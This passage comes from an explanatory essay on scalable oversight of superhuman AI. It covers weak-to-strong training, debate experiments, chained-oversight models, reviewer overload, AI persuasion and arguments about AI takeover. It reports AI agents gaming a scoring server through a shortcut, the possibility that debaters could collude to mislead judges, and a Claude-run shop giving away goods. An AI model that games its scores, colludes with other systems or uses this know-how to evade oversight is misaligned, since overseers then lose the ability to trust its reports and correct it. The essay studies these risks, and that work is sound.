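The OLMo2 students roughly follow the old pattern, but the largest Qwen3 student recovered nearly the whole gap from a teacher that solved only one puzzle in 14. It can't have learned much chess from that teacher. More likely, the training showed it what kind of answer to give, and it drew on chess it had already learned. None of the models solved any puzzles in this test before training, which fits that explanation.

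Uzunoğlu and colleagues then added a small network that filters the teacher's answers by using its internal activations to estimate whether each one is correct. They trained the students only on the answers the filter rated most likely to be correct, about 95% of which were right. The largest Qwen3 student now solved 44.1% of the puzzles, more than the copy trained on correct answers. Working up to that student through intermediate models raised the figure to 48.2%. The filter seems to have helped mainly by selecting better training examples. According to Stockfish, some of the teacher's supposedly wrong moves were also at least as good as the official solutions.

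But the researchers had to train the filter on puzzles with known answers. Those are easy to get in chess, where a much stronger engine can check the solutions, but a person judging a superhuman system may have none for the hardest problems. These models were also far from superhuman, since even the best failed on nearly half the puzzles.

A 2026 experiment outside chess produced an even larger improvement. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes work on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a small teacher model and a larger student model. Nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 developed new methods that recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

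The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks. One worked for checking mathematics and computer code, but the other failed on code. When they tried one of the agents' best methods on one of Anthropic's production models, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The agents could also submit predictions any number of times to a server that scored them against the correct answers. Even so, they sometimes looked for ways to raise the score without solving the intended problem. In the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it could score well without using the teacher. The researchers could recognise this as a shortcut because they understood the task. On a task they couldn't understand, they might have mistaken the higher score for progress.

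## Does oversight still work as the gap grows?

When people don't understand a task, a second AI system could look for shortcuts like this one and explain them. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers to a question over several rounds, and a weaker judge, a person or another AI model, decides which answer is right.

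Debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly. If so, a judge who would have missed a flaw may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues unopposed for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

### What people gain from hearing both sides

In the first trials with human judges, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 by letting the debaters read a text that the judges couldn't see. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive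 helped further. In consultancy, judges agreed more often with a stronger consultant, whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy fell.

When the judge can't read the text being debated, debaters can easily help by quoting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. So some of the early gains probably came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

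Two newer trials asked people about scientific and technical claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers claims about COVID-19, judged by people with either mainstream or sceptical views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

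| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream views | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Little-known subjects | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known subjects | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 trial, sceptical judges gained as much from debate as mainstream ones. Consultancy, which relies on a single adviser, did the most damage when the adviser argued against what mainstream judges already believed. Their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

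The 16-point gain in the other trial is less impressive than it looks. The judges chose between two statements, and they started below the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, which isn't clearly better than guessing.

Judges were right more often when they were confident. Among those who saw a debate on the statement they were judging, 61% of answers were right afterwards, compared with 74% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could therefore act on the confident verdicts and review the rest. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65% accuracy. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not help.

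### When the judge is a weaker AI

People can't judge every answer an AI system gives, so weaker AI models would have to do much of the work. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges, here without giving them any belief about the subject beforehand:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
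| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges knew the answer before the debate, so a bad argument could mislead them more than a good one could help.

Elasky and colleagues found a possible reason for such mixed results. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where they could check every answer. One strong model proposed a solution, and a second was free to agree or disagree and gave its reasons. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, this critic helped the weak judge tell right solutions from wrong ones, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong ones. It made no difference in the other two.

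The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed a sample of the judge's correct verdicts in one unsuccessful pairing. The judge had worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one, when it otherwise mostly summarised the arguments. A single criticism helped as much as a full debate with rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

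A superhuman critic would easily be better than the judge, but its objections get harder to check as the gap grows, because a judge can only check the ones it can follow. Max had this problem with the honest warning in his game of Deception Chess.

### Judges who already trust the machine

In most debate experiments, the judges don't know which answer the AI would have given by itself. Real overseers often will, and they may expect a system with a good record to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects their judgement. The study gave 192 people difficult questions from unfamiliar fields, which participants could discuss with GPT-4. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right.

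Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Those questions matter most for oversight, because someone who accepted every answer would score 75% without catching any mistakes.

In a second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. We would expect this from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

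Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people give their own answer when they know it and accept the model's when they don't. That strategy beats the model only while people know things the model doesn't, so it helps less as models improve.

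### A chain of overseers

If the gap between a person and a superhuman system is too large, systems of intermediate ability might bridge it. A trusted system would check one slightly stronger than itself. If the stronger system passed, it would become trusted and check the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) works out when such a chain should help.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. Each AI model has a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' replies. It also has two ratings for each oversight game, one as the overseer and one as the overseen system. The usual Elo formula turns the difference between the two sides' game ratings into the overseer's chance of success.

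A model's rating in a game depends on its general rating, g, in three stages:

- Below some minimum g₁, the rating stays flat, because the model can't really play. A toddler who gets a little cleverer still loses every chess game.
- Between g₁ and g₂, it rises by α points for each point of general ability.
- Above g₂, it is flat again, because the model already plays as well as the game allows. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one of them is far more intelligent.

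Engels and colleagues tested this by having language models write programs for a simple counting game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the three stages.

Now suppose that the system we want to check is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that both sides are in the middle stage with a slope α of 1. Let D be the stronger system's lead over the first overseer in the oversight game. Two systems of equal general ability then differ by D − 400 in the game. If we divide the climb into n equal steps, the overseen system at each step is also 400/n points more capable in general. Since every step has to succeed:

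lead at each step = D − 400 + 400/n

chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^(lead/400))]^n

If the first overseer starts level in the game, D is 0 and a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each one and succeeds 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 57.7% of the time. The table compares this with an overseer that starts behind:

| Steps | Overseer starts level | 300 points behind | 400 points behind |
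|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 13.0% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

The chain helps in the first column because the game favours the overseer. An overseer that is 400 points less capable in general but evenly matched in the game would have a 400-point advantage in the game over a system of its own general ability. In the last column, the game favours neither side. Even if the steps were tiny, each would succeed slightly less than half the time, so adding steps makes failure more likely.

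By the same formula, two steps are better than one only if the game favours an equally capable overseer by more than about 174 points, which means the overseer wins more than 73% of the time. In the middle column the advantage is only 100 points, so two steps do worse than one. Too many steps also hurt in the first column, because each one adds another chance to fail.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often the best chain would succeed in four real oversight games, again with a general gap of 400 points. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for Debate, where a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%, and 9 to 14% for the other three games.

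Debate was still promising in one way, because more capable debaters didn't make the judge's task much harder. Judges got better as their general ability rose, while debaters' ratings stayed about the same, partly because each debater faced an equally strong opponent. However, this assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, and advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

These estimates don't measure how well people would do, because language models played every role and the games were much simpler than real oversight. The researchers also told the models to work against their overseers, and a system that had learned to do so might behave differently. The formula treats the steps as independent, but in practice one failure could lead to another.

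Oversight would also have to keep working. If a single failure meant losing control for good, and each round of oversight had a 99% chance of success, the chance of getting through 69 rounds would be about 50%.

### More work than anyone can read

The model assigns an overseer a chance of success at each check, but doesn't account for whether the overseer has time to make it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year using AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how the company coped.

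By April 2026 developers were submitting 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The number of people reviewing changes had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The type of review changed too:

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
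| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the "before" figures also describe early 2025, the number of changes that received no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't unusually likely to need a quick repair. But these measures of quality miss defects that nobody has found yet. The evidence also comes from only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about using AI. Its reviewers couldn't give each change as much attention as before, though they hadn't become worse at judging code.

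Scientific journals face a similar imbalance. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that reviewers used to treat polished, thorough writing as a sign of careful work, but that AI now lets authors produce it without effort. One author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle. Kostakos expects AI systems to eventually write and review the papers.

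### Persuasive systems

Even an overseer with enough time may have to resist a very persuasive system. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and then rated it again. Those who talked to an AI model moved about 13 points further towards the position it argued for than people who had chatted about something non-political.

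Random members of the public moved people by 4.7 points. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3, even though they had helped choose the issues and prepared in advance. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The coached debaters reached 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

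Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how fast. Its average reply was 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Conversations with more factual claims shifted opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. But the number of claims can't explain everything, because the slowed-down AI still made about 12 per conversation and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, who apparently made four or five.

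When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the AI's effect had faded and less than 2 points remained. That fading does little to help oversight if the judge has to approve or reject something straight away.

However, these participants were discussing political opinions with a single persuader, not acting as judges, and nobody challenged its claims. In a debate, an opponent can challenge them, and a word limit like the one Carro and colleagues used should remove much of the advantage of writing more.

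### Making the overseer's job smaller

AI reviewers can take on some of the extra reading. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. When AI reviewers raised a point that the human reviewers had missed, it was correct 82% of the time. But AI reviewers repeated each other's criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer is likely to add less than a second person would.

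Using different models on a panel of AI judges may help. When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels of different models but fell from 51% to 48% in panels of identical models. In the identical panels, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. This is evidence against the hope that the truth has a natural advantage in an argument, at least when the judges are all the same model.

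Another way to help the overseer is to ask for work that a simple program can check. For example, an AI system can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a proof checker can check every step. The checker can be far less capable than the system that found the proof. This resembles the final stage in the model by Engels and colleagues, where the overseer plays perfectly and a stronger opponent gains no advantage.

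Someone still has to make sure the program checks the right thing. A perfect proof of the wrong statement is useless, and software can pass its tests without doing what its users wanted. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on a well-known set of programming problems, the arguments exposed cases where the tests didn't match the instructions. Many important questions, such as whether a policy is wise, have no test.

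Developers can also limit what a system may do without human review. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Requiring a person to approve every gift and every sale below cost would have prevented some of these losses, and that person wouldn't have needed to be any better than Claude at running a shop.

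Such rules are harder to write when nobody can tell in advance which actions are dangerous. If developers respond by requiring approval for nearly everything, reviewers will be as overloaded as those at the software company. Some checks can happen later and on many results at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers monitor a system's results over days or weeks and retrain it when they find a problem, while other people watch individual decisions. Later checks can prevent a mistake from happening again, but they come too late if the first one is irreversible.

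Reviewers also need to know when to step in and have the power to do so. Without both, according to Gaube and colleagues, an organisation may create an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but can't prevent it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach suits AI agents poorly, because people use agents to avoid supervising every step. Many agents may also fall outside the high-risk category.

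## Does the lesson of chess hold outside the board?

Chess shows that people can fall hopelessly behind a machine at a single task, but it leaves out most of what decides a business rivalry, a scientific race or a war. Researchers disagree about whether those missing features would help people or machines.

### What a small game leaves out

Players can fill the nine squares of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in at most 362,880 orders, and a child can learn to play without ever losing. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses the game as an example of a task with no headroom, meaning no room to improve on what people already do.

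Machines may be able to get further ahead of people in games with more options. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a chess player has about 35 moves to choose from on average and a Go player about 250. The best programs' lead over people also looks larger in Go than in chess. Two games can't establish a rule, but if the pattern continues, chess understates how far a machine could get ahead in the real world, which offers far more options than either game.

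Chess restrains the stronger side in other ways. An engine has to wait for its turn and can't recruit its opponent's pieces. An engine that starts without its queen can't buy another, while an AI system that starts with little money could earn or steal more, hire people and lie about its plans. Both chess players also know all the rules, whereas in the real world a scientist can discover a weapon or a drug that nobody else knew was possible.

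Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026) reported on 1 October, citing the journal *Nature*, that an American system had beaten the world's best players at Stratego. In this board game, players can bluff because they can't see what an enemy piece is until two pieces clash. The system learned by playing against itself, and it estimates what the hidden pieces are before each move. Being able to bluff evidently isn't enough to protect people, even though hidden information used to look like an obstacle for machines. But Stratego still has fixed rules and a single opponent, so we can infer little from it about finding allies or gathering resources.

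### A small advantage against a big head start

The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that a machine could take control from people without a brilliant plan, by consistently making slightly better decisions than they do, because small gains accumulate. The essay offers little evidence, and its conclusion follows partly from its definition of intelligence as the ability to get one's way against opposition.

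Grace points out that money, allies and a good reputation also help in gaining power, and that AI systems may start without them. The systems may have no right to own property, and their owners may keep whatever the systems earn.

A standard problem in probability, the gambler's ruin, shows how skill and starting resources combine. Suppose two sides hold 100 units of resources between them and bet one unit at a time until one side has everything. If the more skilled side starts with a units and wins each bet with probability p, its chance of ending up with everything is:

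(1 − r^a) / (1 − r^100), where r = (1 − p) / p

| Chance of winning each bet | Starts with 1 unit | Starts with 10 units | Starts with 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 51% | 4% | 34% | 88% |
| 55% | 18% | 87% | over 99% |
| 60% | 33% | 98% | over 99% |

A side that starts with a tenth of the resources will probably lose if it wins 51% of the bets, but will almost certainly take everything if it wins 60%. People's head start would therefore protect them well against a slightly better opponent but poorly against a much better one. The odds games in chess followed a similar pattern.

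The model understates people's chances in one respect, because it has them keep betting. In reality they could refuse to trade with an AI system, or switch it off while it was still weak. But it also leaves out an advantage the stronger side would usually have. Each bet in the model is equally hard to win however much a side owns, whereas money and influence usually make it easier to get more.

### Does intelligence help less with long-range plans?

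Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that chess is misleading because people in a real contest would have AI tools of their own. They distinguish short-term systems from long-term ones. A short-term system produces something people can judge on its merits, such as a computer program or a bridge design. A long-term system pursues a strategy over years, and nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until it has played out.

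They argue that people would lose control to a powerful long-term system only if short-term systems were much less useful in several important fields. Otherwise, people could use short-term systems to keep up.

Barak and Edelman doubt that long-term systems would have such an advantage, because the world is too chaotic. Detailed weather models beat simple rules of thumb for several days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast extends ahead, and eventually nobody can do better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics. An AI engineer might be far better than a human one, while an AI chief executive might be hardly better.

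Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, companies would choose leaders with cognitive test scores in the top 0.1%. Their evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, even though the executives earned three times as much.

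But in the same figures, executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.6 and then 0.85. This suggests that the ability the tests measure matters for running larger organisations, or at least for getting the job. Comparisons among people also can't show how useful an ability far beyond the human range would be.

Research on forecasting also suggests that skilled people can predict further ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters, the most accurate people in the field, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Prediction must have a limit, as it does for weather at about 15 days, but nobody knows how close the best forecasters are to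 it in politics or business.

A good strategist may not need to see very far ahead. A company can make a decision, see what happens and decide again, and a slightly better decision each month may be enough to overtake a rival. Chess engines usually win this way too, since they rarely see to the end of the game when they choose a move. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay adds that an AI system would need to find only one long-range plan that worked. This is less worrying if a failed attempt could alert people to the danger.

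Barak and Edelman also think long-range planning will be hard to train. Suppose a system is rewarded only for completing a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so on the longer task it will hardly ever get a reward to learn from. AlphaZero could return to any chess position and try a different move, but nobody can return a real company or country to an earlier state and try a different decision.

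Developers have found a partial substitute in forecasting. According to Hindustan Times, they can give a bot only the information available at some past date and run it on the same questions as often as they like. This works for testing predictions, but it can't show how rivals would have responded if the bot had acted on its predictions.

### Experiments and the amount of thinking

Even a system that thinks much faster than people may have to wait for real-world tests. If a drug takes one year of thinking and four years of trials, a system that did the thinking instantly would still need four years. Mathematics and software have few such delays. Grace describes, but doesn't predict, a future in which AI speeds up science enormously only where thinking takes most of the time, and not in medicine. She guesses that machines have a lot of room to outdo people in the fields that matter. A better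 scientist might also need fewer trials or run many projects at once.

Grace also argues that people owe their power mostly to shared knowledge and their ability to work together, so we shouldn't expect a machine slightly cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

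This is a good argument against the idea of a single genius machine, but developers can run many copies of an AI system. Grace accepts that the outcome depends on how much thinking the machines do altogether. She thinks they probably couldn't take over the world if they did slightly more thinking than von Neumann, but probably could if they did as much as a million human civilisations. She also thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating with each other. She concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern, but not that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

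### Could people trust their own tools?

People's abilities grow as their tools improve. Grace notes that an AI system making art by itself would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use AI too. Using a tool is slower than using one's own abilities, as a calculator is slower than mental arithmetic, but a few seconds make little difference to a large financial decision.

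Experiments on human–AI teams are a reason for caution, because people working with an AI that outperformed them did worse on average than the AI alone. The defensive tools might also be unreliable. Grace argues that people will hesitate to give important jobs to AI systems whose aims they can't verify, and may prefer a less capable system they trust. But if developers train the defensive tools the same way they train those systems, people have a similar reason to doubt the tools.

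Nor does a tool need hostile aims to fail. A defensive system could have a hidden flaw like KataGo's.

Barak and Edelman suggest building tools that have narrow, short-term goals and produce results people can test. They acknowledge that training on short tasks could accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, but think this would be easier to avoid than giving a long-term system the right goals. Their proposal is most convincing for work that can be reliably checked, such as proving that a program has no security holes of a certain kind. It is less convincing for strategic advice, because the people who most need the advice may be unable to judge it.

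They also doubt that greater intelligence helps much with manipulation, and compare it to how little a person's intelligence helps in persuading a dog to give up a bone. The AI that was more persuasive than champion debaters is evidence against this.

### Are other fields following chess?

Programming contests have followed chess, but much faster:

| Date | Contest | Best human result | Best AI result |
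|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AtCoder finals, open-ended problem | 1st | 2nd |
| 2025 | ICPC world finals | at most 11 of 12 problems | 12 of 12 problems |
| July 2026 | AtCoder finals, problems with exact solutions | 4,300 points | 8,300 points |
| August 2026 | International Olympiad in Informatics | 498.27 of 600 | 535.4 of 600 |

AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, invites some of the world's best programmers to its finals. In 2025, Przemysław Dębiak of Poland narrowly beat an OpenAI model in a ten-hour contest. A year later, the organisers chose an open-ended problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

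The system also solved all five problems in the other division, including two that no human finalist solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it had no internet access. The organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards. This was an exhibition match at an event OpenAI sponsored, and nobody limited the system to the computing power of a human contestant's machine. The lack of a limit matters more for judging how efficiently the system solves problems than for judging whether people can still win.

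The ICPC is the main contest for university teams. The Decoder reports that several of OpenAI's general-purpose models would together have won it in 2025, and that one of them solved a problem no human team solved. At the olympiad in informatics, for secondary-school students, OpenAI's system was in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports the higher 2026 score in the table, which is from a different developer's system. That system had the same time, internet and submission limits as the students, but its developers reported the result themselves.

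The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, held in Shanghai in July, produced no clear winner between people and AI. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their systems had scored 42 out of 42. Seven of the 666 students also earned full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and Xiaohongshu said the organisers graded the solutions. An investor, Deedy Das, also reported perfect scores for four other AI systems in tests he ran himself.

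When both sides get a perfect score, the result can't show who is better. Contest problems are also designed so that people can solve them within hours. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) mentions a test of 25 unpublished research problems on which every AI model scored below 10%. Research mathematics may still be within AI's reach, though. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims that its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture.

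### Forecasting

Forecasting is a better test of real-world judgement, because nobody knows the answers when the contest begins. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead but projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

Metaculus's next controlled comparison was already close. Ten professional forecasters and a team of leading bots answered the same 99 questions between January and April, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The bot team averaged −1.25 against the professionals, where zero would mean equal accuracy, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The plausible range for the new score was −4.87 to 2.37, so Metaculus couldn't rule out that the professionals' narrow lead was due to chance. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

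On 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours on it and beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of those startups, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

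People may still outperform AI on some kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, though they had no current measurements. Governments need such forecasts to choose between policies.

The cup's questions also covered only about four months. Barak and Edelman's argument is about plans that take years, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over such periods.

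### Where the measure is less certain

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve by working out the rules as they play. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's usual software, at a cost of $26,000. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with software adapted to the model.

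Much of this difference seems to depend on how well the system keeps track of what it has done. In July, OpenAI tripled an earlier model's score by letting it keep its previous reasoning and condense its history when it got too long. Although the lower score is better for comparing models under the same conditions, the higher one is better evidence of what people would be competing against, since nobody has to use a system in its weakest form. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* has since reported newer leading models from Anthropic and Google, so even the higher score may not be the current limit.

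In November 2026, the best people still had a clear lead over chatbots in fantasy football, where entrants pick imaginary teams and score points from real players' performances. Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) analysed seven teams run by chatbots over the first eight rounds of the season. The teams averaged 499 points, compared with 502 for a typical person and about 575 for the top 1,000. One former champion thinks people are better at judging who will play, because this depends on injuries and club managers' choices. The sample is small, however, and a purpose-built model had finished in the top 0.5% the previous season.

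### Winning a contest and keeping a job

A person can lose to a machine in a contest and still keep a job, especially if the job involves more than the contest does. A contest problem comes with exact instructions and automatic scoring, whereas a programmer often has to find out what a customer wants and check whether the finished program does it. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically useful work. People also still enter contests that they would lose to a machine. *Oxford team takes gold medal in the Northwestern European Regional Programming Contest* (University of Oxford, 2026) reports that 139 teams competed in a European regional round of the ICPC on 29 November 2026.

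Forecasters have less protection because their job is close to the contest itself. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes FutureSearch's cofounder as saying that the company's own superforecaster knows "he's not secure in his job".

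Even if machines became better at everything, people could still have useful work to do. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a task. Suppose an AI system with a robot body and a person can each do the following in an hour, if they spend the whole hour on one task:

| Worker | Designs | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 10 |
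| Person | 1 | 1 |

If the AI system splits its hour evenly, it completes 50 designs and five inspections. If the person takes over one inspection, the AI system saves six minutes and makes ten more designs. Together they complete 60 designs and the same five inspections. The person gives up one design to do the inspection. Both sides therefore gain if the person receives something worth between one and ten designs.

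This guarantees gains from trade, but not a living wage. If an hour of the AI system's time costs £500, each of its inspections costs £50, so nobody will pay a person more than £50 to do one. If the hourly cost falls to £5, the most a person can earn per inspection falls to 50 pence. The person could still buy ten designs with that, compared with the one they would have made alone, but they couldn't buy lunch unless food had also become much cheaper.

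Human wages would stay higher if machine time remained scarce and expensive. Those wages would buy less if the owners of AI systems drove up the price of land and energy. The argument also assumes that the stronger side would rather trade than take what it wants.

Keeping a job is also different from keeping a say in what happens. Barak and Edelman describe an AI adviser that recommends a decision and explains how it would improve something measurable, such as market share, but leaves the choice to the company's leaders. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy that has no short explanation and would pay off only if the company followed it for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would trust a system this much. But if companies run by AI kept earning more than their rivals, boards might feel they had to, and people would lose their say without any AI seizing control.

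## How far could augmentation raise human ability, and how soon?

If a company's board members could think as well as an AI system, they might feel less pressure to hand decisions to it. This is the hope behind cognitive augmentation. Stimulant drugs and brain implants are used on adults. Embryo selection would affect the next generation, gene editing could in principle change either adults or the next generation, and whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain into a computer. Only the drugs and implants have measured effects on what people can do.

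### Stimulant drugs

Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. All three increase the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, and start working within hours.

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies of people who had slept normally. They measured effects in standard deviations, as the studies of human–AI teams did. The effect was 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, while dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect. A gain of 0.21 would move an average person to about the 58th percentile. Methylphenidate had larger effects on some abilities, such as recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). An earlier analysis of 48 studies, *Prescription Stimulants'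 Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), also found that stimulants had small but significant effects.

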